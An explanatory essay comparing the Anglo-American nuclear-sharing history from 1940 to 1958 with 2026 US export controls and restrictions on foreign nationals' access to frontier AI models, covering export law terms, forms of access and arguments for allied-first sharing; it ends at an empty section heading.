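# Sharing Sensitive Technology with Allies First, and Restricting Foreign Nationals' Access to Frontier AI Models

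## What allied-first sharing is, and who counts as a foreign person

Allied-first sharing is the practice of giving a sensitive technology, or knowledge about it, to chosen allies before other countries or instead of them. The United States shared nuclear weapons knowledge this way under agreements with Britain in 1943 and 1958. It now does something similar with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build several of these models, and in 2026 the US government began to help decide who may use them.

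In both cases a state, or a company inside it, has something useful and dangerous and must decide who else may have it. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a hospital repair its network or help a criminal break in. If the holder keeps the model at home, its allies can't use it for repairs or help test it. If the holder sells it to anyone who wants it, rivals get it as soon as allies do.

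### Three decisions

The holder of a sensitive technology has to decide which governments to trust, which foreign organisations and private users to serve, and which foreigners to employ to work on it.

The United States can treat a country as a partner and still restrict its access to AI technology. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners (Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain) signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting the technology behind AI, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The next day the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to five more countries, including Singapore, would need a licence, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Britain had also faced a possible restriction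 in September, when the White House wanted to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, could examine them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

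Foreign organisations and users are a much larger group, which includes banks, power companies, software firms and private subscribers. Developers used to decide on their own which of them got access. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

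Foreign staff are few, but they can see far more than customers can, including code and training methods. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that developers should keep hiring them and rely on vetting, which means checking a person's background, ties and conduct before and during access to secrets.

A country can qualify under one of these decisions but not another. Before Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026, UK AISI helped to test the model's safeguards. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5. The order made no exception for Britons or for Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that a second letter, two weeks later, exempted "certain trusted partners",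 their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. A foreign engineer at Anthropic could then work with Mythos 5, while an allied government's agencies needed a licence to use it.

### What the holder can share

"Access" can mean at least six different things, listed here from least to most revealing. They also differ in whether the provider can revoke them.

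Test results reveal the least, because they describe what a model can do and where its safeguards failed without including the model itself. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier models and good practice in testing them, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). A government can stop sending results, but it can't take back those a partner has already read. The damage is usually modest, since results become outdated when the next model appears.

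An ordinary customer gets remote access with safeguards on. The user types requests and receives answers, the model stays on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and filters and training make it refuse dangerous requests. The developer can end this access within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the June order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the company said the same day that it was removing access for all users. But customers keep the answers they have already collected, and a rival can train its own model on them, a method called distillation. Lin Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Anthropic said in September it had disrupted such efforts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot had earlier denied that distillation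 explained the gains in its Kimi K3 model.

With the safeguards off, the same remote connection is useful to specialists. A security researcher testing her own network for weaknesses, for example, needs a model that won't refuse to attack it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists giving vetted experts models both with and without guardrails among the reasonable arguments for tiered access. The developer can close these accounts as quickly as any other, but a user who has already found a way into a widely used program keeps that knowledge. A mistake about one user therefore does more harm than it would with the safeguards on.

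Pre-release access lets an outside body test a model before the public can use it. This access also normally runs over a connection that the developer can cut, but the tester keeps its advance knowledge of what is coming. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up such a preview for the American government. RUSI describes the preview as voluntary on paper and says the government receives it before every other partner, when a model reaches a classified capability threshold.

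Training methods and code are harder to recover. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they receive source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can revoke a visiting researcher's password or building pass, but it has to rely on contracts, law and the researcher's good faith to protect what they have learned about how the company trains its models.

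Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, come last. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer, so the developer can't cut off access. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most leading Chinese developers release their best models for anyone to download. No later change of policy in Beijing could recall those copies. A developer that gave weights to one ally would be relying on that ally's computer security for as long as the model remained worth stealing.

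The nuclear precedent belongs near the bottom of this list, beside training methods and weights. In the 1940s, Britain and the United States mostly exchanged scientists' knowledge, which neither side could take back. Today's holder of a frontier model can give an ally remote access for a month and then end it, an option the wartime governments lacked.

The question of remote use also arises for computing power, which is an ingredient of models rather than a form of access to them. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes a loophole that let Chinese companies rent the best American chips in data centres abroad when they could not buy them. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls goods and technology with both civil and military uses, issued a rule against this.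 The announcement (BIS, 2026) uses the term "super intelligence", which has been the US government's official term for AI since September. According to Lin Feng, the rule covers certain overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other restricted places, and some existing operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to keep operating.

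### Classification and export control

A government has two main legal methods for keeping technology away from foreigners, and they start from opposite assumptions.

Classified information belongs to the state, and people may see it only if the state has investigated and cleared them and they have a reason to see it. American nuclear weapons information has its own legal category, Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists and stays secret unless the government releases it. The state can share classified material with an ally through an agreement between the two governments.

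Under export control, a company owns the item and can generally sell it or show it to people at home as it likes. It needs a licence only to pass a controlled item abroad or to a foreigner. BIS runs this system for items with both civil and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The company has to work out who its customers and employees are, and it faces penalties if it gets this wrong.

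A security clearance is a judgement about a person, while an export licence depends mostly on the item, its destination and its intended use. Export control therefore puts no obstacle in the way of a citizen with heavy debts and a grudge against his employer. The same is true of a permanent resident, whom export law does not count as foreign. In a case from October 2026, US prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid an audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room. He is a Saudi citizen but also a lawful permanent resident of the United States, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*.

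Frontier models have so far come under export control because private companies own them. Applying export controls to models is recent and contested. A January 2025 rule extended the controls to model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The law firm Mayer Brown says it is novel for the Commerce Department to treat a model itself as a controlled item, and equally novel to treat remote use of a model as an export.

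### Four terms

A *foreign person*, in US export law, is anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Foreign companies also count. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* include tourists, students, scholars and diplomats in the United States. A French chemist working in Boston on a student visa is therefore a foreign person, but would stop being one on receiving a green card. The press and many officials say "foreign national" instead, and Boston College's *Key Definitions* note that the two phrases are often used as synonyms. In ordinary speech, though, a French chemist with a green card is still a foreign national, so a company that receives an order about "foreign nationals" has to find out which meaning applies.

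A *deemed export* happens when someone shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, this counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If an engineer in Texas lets an Indian colleague on a work visa read a controlled design on her screen, she has exported the design to India. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from an accelerator laboratory in California, lists reading plans, conversations and hands-on training as ways this can happen.

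An *is-informed letter* is a letter in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for named items, without publishing a rule. A company that ships those items without a licence breaks the regulations (Venable, 2024). If two firms make the same pump and BIS writes to only one of them about sales to a certain buyer, that firm must apply for a licence, while its competitor may go on selling. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before it published its rule of 7 October that year (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). The order that Anthropic received in June 2026 was also an is-informed letter.

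A *safety institute* is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Testers might spend two weeks trying to make an unreleased model write a working computer virus, then tell the developer which methods worked. Britain's institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

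### The reasons on each side

Supporters of allied-first sharing give three reasons for it. One is that allies employ skilled people, and a second team may find faults that the first missed. Anthropic cited UK AISI's work on Fable 5 as part of its case that the safeguards were strong. This shows that Anthropic valued the help, but the argument still needs evidence that British testers found faults American testers would have missed.

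Common defence is another reason to share with allies first. Allies run connected networks and share intelligence, so a flaw left open in one country can expose the others. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said the administration should not have withheld Mythos from the Five Eyes because America relies on those relationships. The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The argument can be tested by checking whether allies with early access repaired their systems sooner.

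The remaining reason is influence, since an ally that depends on American technology has a motive to guard it by American standards. The San Francisco Declaration rests on something like this exchange. The State Department, quoted in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), says partners gain by "agreeing on what must be protected and committing to protect it together". But using this kind of influence weakens it. RUSI argues that the June cut-off showed allied users they could lose a model overnight, and that it strengthened the case in Europe for home-grown models.

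The case for exclusion rests on delay and on leaks. If a rival is only slightly behind, even a short delay may matter. 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, puts China's best models about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, concluded that "every month counts". Lin Feng cites an unnamed source who expects the November chip rule to push Zhipu's next model into 2027. That forecast concerns computing power and does not measure how much time a country gains by turning away foreign users or engineers.

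The leak argument is that fewer people with access means fewer people who can steal, and that people with ties to a rival state are the most likely to try. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that a thief doesn't need to take a whole model, because knowing what a company is working on and with whom is already valuable. Mint reports her warning alongside the recorder case and the January 2026 conviction of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets to benefit China. These cases show that insiders are a danger, but whether excluding foreign nationals would have stopped them depends on each person's legal status. The alleged spy at OpenAI would not have been excluded.

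### Main dates, 1943 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 1943 | Roosevelt and Churchill sign the Quebec Agreement on joint work on the atomic bomb |
| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, which closes off American nuclear secrets to Britain |
| 3 July 1958 | The United States and Britain sign the Mutual Defence Agreement and resume nuclear sharing |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS publishes new licence requirements for advanced chips bound for China |
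| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI safety summit and launches its safety institute |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump issues an executive order on voluntary government previews of frontier models |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 30 June 2026 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 25 September 2026 | Stan reports that the White House wants US review before UK AISI tests new American models |
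| 11 October 2026 | The Telegraph reports that the administration has dropped that request |
| 15 November 2026 | Ten countries sign the San Francisco Declaration |
| 19 November 2026 | The BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect |

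## How Britain gained, lost and regained American nuclear secrets, 1940 to 1958

At first Britain was ahead of the United States in nuclear weapons research and was reluctant to share its work. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Uranium-235 is the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Physicists had assumed several tons, but Frisch and Peierls arrived at about one kilogram, according to Lee (2022) in *Crucial?*. The British government set up a committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, to check the idea. In the summer of 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb was feasible but very costly, and thought one might be ready by the end of 1943.

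From 1940 Britain shared some of its nuclear research with Washington, along with other military science, but received little in return because the Americans had made little progress of their own. The MAUD reports had almost no effect at first. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, locked them in a safe, and in August 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had responded.

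In October 1941, after his advisers had read the reports, Roosevelt proposed to Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill didn't reply until December, when he promised cooperation but didn't take up the joint project. The historian Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, attributes this to Britain's confidence that it was ahead and its failure to recognise what it could afford. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had a more principled objection. He thought that whoever owned a plant for separating uranium-235 could dictate terms to the rest of the world, and he didn't want Britain to depend on the goodwill of even a friendly neighbour.

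Within a year the United States had overtaken Britain. Britain could not find the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant, while American spending rose quickly after Pearl Harbor. On 30 July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project (code name Tube Alloys), warned Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". Anderson wanted to offer it in exchange for merging the two projects while it still had value. According to *The British Mission*, he made a written offer in August, but by then the US Army was taking over the American project and Britain had much less to bargain with.

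### The restriction of winter 1942 to 1943

James Conant, the president of Harvard, and Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, advised Roosevelt on the bomb. On 14 December 1942 Conant wrote to Bush to argue for cutting the British off. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, reproduces the letter and analyses its reasoning. Conant held that the only reason for allies to share military secrets is to win the war they are fighting together. Britain was not producing bomb fuel, so American knowledge of how to produce it would not help Britain against Germany. By this test, British scientists should learn only about the parts of the project they were already working on. That excluded them from bomb design, reactors and plutonium, an artificial element that reactors make and that can fuel a bomb.

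Conant also considered how the allies might retaliate. Canada could withhold heavy water, which some reactors need, and this would be a nuisance. He worried more that it could withhold uranium ore, because the United States did not yet have enough of its own. He thought the risks were worth taking because secrecy would be easier to control within a smaller group.

A report dated 15 December 1942 recommended that Roosevelt issue clear instructions on exchanging information with the British (National Security Archive, 1942). That month he agreed to share only what Britain could use during the war. American officials stopped sharing information on heavy water production, plutonium, bomb design and one of the main methods of separating uranium. The British responded by keeping their scientists at home, and the Americans then stopped sharing anything. On 16 February 1943, Churchill complained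 in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (Churchill, 1943) that the American War Department was still asking for the results of British experiments while refusing all information about its own.

Conant's test worked against an ally that had fallen behind, although it was clear and sounded fair. Britain had no plants, so it had no wartime use for knowledge about them, and without that knowledge it was unlikely to build any. The test was also hard to apply. Conant admitted in the same letter that the line between research and development was "nebulous" and that the same people often did both.

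British officials looked into building a bomb alone. They estimated that the project would need about 20,000 workers, 500,000 tons of steel and up to £50 million for a uranium separation plant, and that the bomb would probably come too late to affect the war in Europe. They agreed unanimously to approach the Americans again first.

The Americans were also reconsidering, and by March 1943 Bush and Conant had decided they wanted help from James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, and a few of his colleagues. They still suspected that Britain was after a profitable post-war industry, partly because the director of Tube Alloys came from the chemical company ICI. In London that July, Churchill told Bush and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that he had no interest in commercial uses. British officials explained that they wanted the information so that Britain could have its own nuclear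 weapons after the war. Roosevelt had already ordered Bush to renew the exchange, but Bush had not yet received the order.

### The Quebec Agreement, clause by clause

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. It has five clauses and fits on a few sheets of paper.

In the first clause, the two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other. In the second, they promised not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. This gave Britain a formal veto over American use of the bomb, and in July 1945 the British government consented to its use against Japan.

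The third clause forbids either country to give third parties information about the project without the other's consent. A country that shares a secret with an ally usually worries that the ally will pass it on, and this clause was meant to remove that worry. It caused the first serious quarrel under the agreement, over France.

Under the fourth clause, Britain accepted that the American president would decide on what terms it could benefit from atomic energy in industry after the war, because the United States was carrying most of the cost of production. Churchill disclaimed any interest in this possible industry beyond what the president considered fair, in order to get the knowledge for a weapon.

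The fifth clause set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, and set rules for sharing information. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could discuss everything. Research scientists could exchange information fully, but only with people "engaged in the same sections of the field". The clause gave no general right to information about the design, construction and operation of large plants, but the committee would approve "ad hoc arrangements" where these would help to finish the bomb sooner.

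That last provision kept most of Conant's policy in place. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the American programme, the Manhattan Project, disliked sharing with the British and used the wording to avoid it. His biographer Robert Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, points out that the phrase about ad hoc arrangements gave Groves just the language he needed. Knowledge about plants was also what Britain would need most after the war, when it had to make its own bomb fuel.

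The agreement was also politically weak because Roosevelt made it in secret and did not tell Congress. Even Bush had advised him only on the wartime exchange of information, and recalled in a later *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that he had expressly declined to advise on Churchill's political and post-war points. Few people in Washington knew about the promises to Britain, so few would defend them once Roosevelt was gone. Britain published the text only in 1954, according to the official treaty record, UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

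### What British scientists could and could not see

About two dozen British scientists went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, according to the publisher's description of *British Scientists and the Manhattan Project*. They worked alongside Americans and learned a great deal, including much about plutonium. Others advised on the plants for separating uranium.

Hanford, the site in Washington State where reactors made plutonium, was almost entirely closed to British scientists. Chadwick, who headed the British mission, visited once. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) states that Britain sent scientists to every facility in the project. That may be literally true if Chadwick's visit counts, but a single visit would not have taught Britain how to run a production reactor. Wellerstein's account is more reliable on this point, and it fits the wording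 of the fifth clause.

People have argued ever since about how much the British contributed. The official American history called their contribution "in no sense vital" and the engineering part of it "practically nil", while many British accounts claim that Britain invented the bomb. Lee observes that British writers tend to overstate their country's role in joint efforts and American writers to understate it. The American verdict on engineering partly reflects Groves's decision to keep the British away from most of that work. Wellerstein credits them with major contributions at Los Alamos, where Groves let them work.

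Groves asked London for an assurance that it had vetted the British scientists, and accepted the answer without investigating them himself. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he wrote that he could not have taken control of British security checks without insulting America's principal ally. One of the men he accepted was Klaus Fuchs, a naturalised Briton who was spying for the Soviet Union. When a government shares technology with allies first, it nearly always relies on their judgement of the staff they send, and it may know little about how they reached that judgement.

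### The French scientists at Montreal

Britain also had to consider France. In June 1940, as France fell, the physicist Hans von Halban escaped to England with the entire French stock of heavy water. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the leader of French nuclear research, had commissioned him to protect French interests in atomic energy. In 1939 Joliot-Curie's group had patented several inventions for releasing the energy of uranium. Britain employed Halban and some of his colleagues and, in return for the use of the patents, promised to share information with France after the war.

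In November 1942 Halban flew to Montreal to set up a joint British and Canadian laboratory, according to University Affairs' *Rediscovering a secret science lab*. The Nuclear Museum lists five prominent French scientists there: Halban, Lew Kowarski, Bertrand Goldschmidt, Pierre Auger and Jules Guéron. They needed American data and supplies to build the heavy-water reactor they wanted.

They arrived just as Conant's restrictions took effect. A French thesis, *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys (1939-1945)*, describes how the restrictions cut them off from the work in Chicago, where Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction in December 1942. Cooperation only partly resumed after the Quebec Agreement. In 1944 the British physicist John Cockcroft replaced Halban as head of the laboratory, and Groves agreed to provide heavy water for a reactor at Chalk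 River in Ontario. He gave the laboratory data from American research reactors, but nothing from Hanford or about the chemistry of plutonium or how to separate it from other elements.

The quarrel reached a crisis in late 1944, after the liberation of Paris, when Halban went to see Joliot-Curie with British permission. Halban was supposed to give him only the barest outline of the work. Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion* (2025) reprints Groves's account of what followed. American agents questioned Halban when he got back to London, and Groves concluded that he had disclosed vital secrets, which Americans had developed and given to Britain under the Quebec Agreement. In February 1945 Joliot-Curie told Anderson that France would have to turn to Russia if the United States and Britain would not eventually admit it as a full partner.

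Groves was angry that another government could put American secrets at risk while he had to "sit quietly by". But his account leaves out much of Britain's difficulty. London had made its promise to France before it signed the Quebec Agreement, and it could not keep both commitments. The Americans had also accepted the benefits of a laboratory whose leading members had openly declared their loyalty to a third country. Groves trusted Auger's integrity but still expected him to be loyal to France first.

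It is also hard to tell how much the visit gave away. Groves conceded that Halban had confirmed facts Joliot-Curie might already have suspected. The French team had begun the research before the war, and its members in Montreal had been in contact with colleagues in Algiers and, through them, with Joliot-Curie. In May 1945 the French government told Joliot-Curie to start an atomic energy project. French scientists could have done without Halban's report, though it may have saved them some time.

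### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Churchill had tried to make the partnership outlast the war. In September 1944 he and Roosevelt agreed at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State, that "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses would continue after Japan's defeat until both countries agreed to end it. The agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, was another private paper between the two leaders, and Brown writes that Roosevelt never showed it to any member of his government. Roosevelt had, however, told Bush that he favoured complete interchange with Britain after the war. *Bush's Memo of Conference* records Bush's embarrassment at hearing this in front of a British representative, and his private fear that such closeness would have bad effects elsewhere in the world.

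Roosevelt died in April 1945. In November his successor, Harry Truman, signed a short memorandum with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. The three governments soon disagreed about what this meant. Arneson, a State Department official, gives both sides of the 1946 argument in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that Britain had given up its own wartime work to help the joint project and now deserved help with its own plants. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science. He said nobody had told him he was promising designs for a plutonium reactor, and that he would not have signed on that understanding.

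American officials had further reasons to hold back. They feared that a new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations, where they were negotiating over international control of atomic energy. They also worried about putting reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain.

Meanwhile, Congress was writing a law to move the bomb from army to civilian control. Senator Brien McMahon's bill originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, during the debate, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal laboratory, later went to prison for his part in it. The heading of the bill's section on information changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

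Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The Act created the category of Restricted Data, which covered civilian as well as military knowledge, and allowed the death penalty for the most serious cases of disclosure. It also barred the exchange of information with any other nation on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed.

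The Act restricted Britain as much as the Soviet Union because it made no distinction between allies and rivals. Most members of Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised, so they had no reason to add one. The Act was only part of the reason for the break. Groves had withheld plant designs throughout the war, and Truman had already refused to supply them when he signed the Act. It made this policy law, so a president could no longer reverse it without Congress.

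### Building alone, and the bargain of 1948

Britain had begun planning to produce plutonium in September 1945, nearly a year before the Act. Lee dates the best-known argument for a British bomb to October 1946. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had just spoken by telephone with his American counterpart, James Byrnes. Bevin told colleagues that he did not want any future foreign secretary to be talked to as Byrnes had just talked to him, and that Britain must have the bomb with a Union Jack on top of it. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, without the main economic ministers present.

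Brown concludes that Britain built the bomb partly to counter the Soviet threat, and also because it distrusted the United States and wanted to remain a great power. It is harder to say how far the American cut-off caused the decision. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, judged that the idea of an independent deterrent was already well established in 1943, when Churchill accepted the Quebec terms. Continued American help probably would not have persuaded Britain to do without a bomb, though it might have made a British one cheaper, quicker to build and perhaps less independent.

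The United States still needed uranium that Britain held. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new uranium ore equally, and ore piled up unused in Britain while the American programme ran short. In 1947 the Truman administration also had to tell the congressional committee on atomic energy about the Quebec Agreement, including Britain's veto over the use of the bomb. Neither the equal split nor the veto was likely to last once Congress knew about it.

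On 7 January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed on a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement without the status of a treaty. It replaced the Quebec Agreement, and so ended the British veto. It kept the Combined Policy Committee, which would now take all three countries' supplies into account when dividing up the ore. In exchange Britain got technical cooperation, as far as national laws allowed, in nine areas that the committee chose.

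Arneson, writing some years later, says that the United States consistently received most of the ore, while Britain's stocks fell to what it needed for current operations. He also says that the United States was "more restrictive" about sharing information than Britain wished, which he attributes to the 1946 Act. Britain had given up two things that the United States wanted immediately, and American officials could narrowly interpret the promise it received in return.

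After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, Britain pressed for complete collaboration, including on weapons. Fuchs's exposure in February 1950 ended the small chance of agreement. Dean Acheson, then Secretary of State, recalled that the talks went into a "deep freezer" and did not come out in his time. In December 1950, after Truman had mentioned atomic weapons in connection with the Korean War, Attlee flew to Washington and tried to recover the veto. Truman was ready to promise to ask for British consent, but Acheson stopped him, and Attlee went home without a firm written commitment.

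Churchill returned to office in 1951 hoping to shame the Americans into sharing nuclear secrets, but he got nothing of substance from Truman. On 3 October 1952 Britain exploded a plutonium bomb off the coast of Western Australia and became the third nuclear power. The test did not immediately win back American cooperation. A month later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and Britain was years behind again.

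### The laws of 1954 and 1958

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, thought the 1946 Act treated America's NATO allies unreasonably. Congress replaced it with a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954. The new law let the government give allies information they needed to plan and train for nuclear war, such as the size, weight and effects of American weapons, but not the weapons' designs. Brown finds that the new Act brought Britain few practical benefits, partly because Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's adviser on atomic affairs, was less willing to share than the president was.

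In July 1954 the British cabinet decided to develop its own hydrogen bomb. Two years later the US Air Force decided to share some of its target plans with the Royal Air Force, whose new bombers were entering service, and the two governments tentatively agreed to base American Thor missiles in Britain. Brown, drawing on the historian John Baylis, notes that the talks stopped in autumn 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and the United States refused to support them. They resumed early in 1957 under a new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, who knew Eisenhower from the war.

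On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which suggested that Soviet missiles could soon reach American cities. Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower to ask whether the time had come to pool their efforts. Later that month the two men issued a Declaration of Common Purpose in Washington, and Eisenhower promised to seek closer collaboration between the two countries' scientists.

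Eisenhower still needed Congress to change the law. On 2 July 1958 he signed an amendment that allowed the government to share weapon designs, and to transfer nuclear materials and non-nuclear parts of weapons, with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Britain was the only country that clearly met this test, and it signed the Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States the next day. France did not get the same treatment even after it exploded a bomb in 1960.

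### How the Mutual Defence Agreement works

The agreement sets terms for exchanges of information, materials and equipment, with separate rules for each. The two governments then arrange the details.

Information is the broadest category. *House Document 118-156*, a message to Congress on the latest amendment, lists delivery systems and military reactors among the subjects. The two countries may also exchange information about weapons themselves, including how to make and process the nuclear material, when this is necessary to improve the recipient's ability to design, develop or build them. In 1942 Conant would have denied Britain information because it had no programme that could use it, whereas under the 1958 agreement improving the other country's programme is a reason to share.

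The United States supplied the reactor plant for Britain's first nuclear submarine under a separate article on submarine reactors. In 1959 the two countries added Article III bis, which covers transfers of nuclear material and weapon parts. Under this article Britain sent plutonium to the United States and received enriched uranium and tritium, a form of hydrogen used in bombs. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* states that the agreement does not allow either country to transfer complete nuclear weapons or control over them.

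The new agreement keeps the third-party rule from Quebec, under which neither country may pass on what it has received to another government without permission. Unlike the Quebec agreement, it rests on an Act of Congress, so a new president or an uninformed committee is much less likely to undo it by accident.

Most of the agreement had no end date, but both governments had to renew Article III bis periodically. A British memorandum from 2004, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, describes a ten-year cycle. If the governments had missed a renewal, transfers of material and equipment under the article would have stopped, though they could still have exchanged information.

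An amendment signed on 25 July 2024 removed that deadline by striking out "prior to December 31, 2024" wherever the phrase occurs in the treaty article (UK government, 2024). *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), by IPFM, a group of independent experts on nuclear materials, calls this the key change.

Other changes make the agreement more equal. Britain may now send submarine reactor technology to the United States as well as receive it, and UK Defence Journal's *Britain proposes removing expiry date from UK-US nuke pact* ranks this among the three most notable changes. Britain also no longer has to compensate the United States for damage that an American-supplied reactor causes abroad. Instead, the two countries waive claims against each other. They will settle disagreements by talking, with no outside court or arbitrator. The new text also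 updates the rules for protecting shared information if the agreement ends.

In September 2024, seven members of the British Parliament called for a debate on the permanent extension, arguing that it breached both countries' obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. The Ministry of Defence maintains that the cooperation is consistent with the treaty and points out that no weapons change hands. Without the old deadline, both legislatures have lost a regular occasion to review the arrangement.

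### Why Washington changed its mind

Sputnik probably let Eisenhower do quickly what he already wanted to do. The rapprochement had begun before the launch, with the US Air Force offering target plans in 1956 and Eisenhower and Macmillan resuming talks on strategy months before Sputnik. Still, Sputnik is the usual explanation for the reversal, and the timing gives that some support. Macmillan had his declaration within three weeks of the launch, after British prime ministers had asked for much the same thing for more than a decade and failed. The shock also reached Congress, which had to change the law before the two countries could cooperate fully.

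Britain's hydrogen bomb does more to explain how much Britain gained from the renewed exchange than why the exchange was reopened. Britain's first attempts, in the spring of 1957, fell well short of the power its scientists had planned for. The first fully successful test came in November, after the two leaders had issued their declaration, so it cannot have prompted the declaration. But by the time Congress voted in the summer of 1958, Britain had carried out another successful test, in April, and could show that it understood the most advanced weapons. An ally with only a few simple fission bombs might have formally met the "substantial progress" requirement, but American scientists would have had less to learn from it and less reason to speak freely.

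The third explanation is that Britain had things to trade. It had provided bases for American bombers since 1948, was about to take American missiles, and could offer plutonium and the results of its own weapons research. These assets mattered, but earlier ones had not won Britain access to weapon designs. In 1948 it gave up its half of the new uranium ore and its veto over the use of the American bomb for nine areas of limited exchange. The bomber bases did not win it access to the designs in the years that followed either.

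By 1958, keeping the secret was less valuable than it had been. In 1946 many Americans believed that they alone knew how to make an atomic bomb, and that any disclosure, even to Britain, might end the monopoly. The Soviet Union then tested a fission bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in 1953, and Britain built both kinds of weapon without American designs. Withholding the information no longer kept the bomb from either country, and mainly forced Britain to spend money solving problems that American laboratories had already solved. Sharing could still leak newer designs to Moscow, as the spy cases had shown, but a leak would now threaten the American lead in weapon quality rather than a monopoly.

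This also makes 1958 an awkward precedent for a government that wants to reward restraint with access. Britain received the most help after it had built two kinds of bomb, having received the least when it had none. Under the amended law, an ally that had agreed to do without nuclear weapons could not have qualified for the same designs.

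## Deciding which countries qualify, and what rivals may be told

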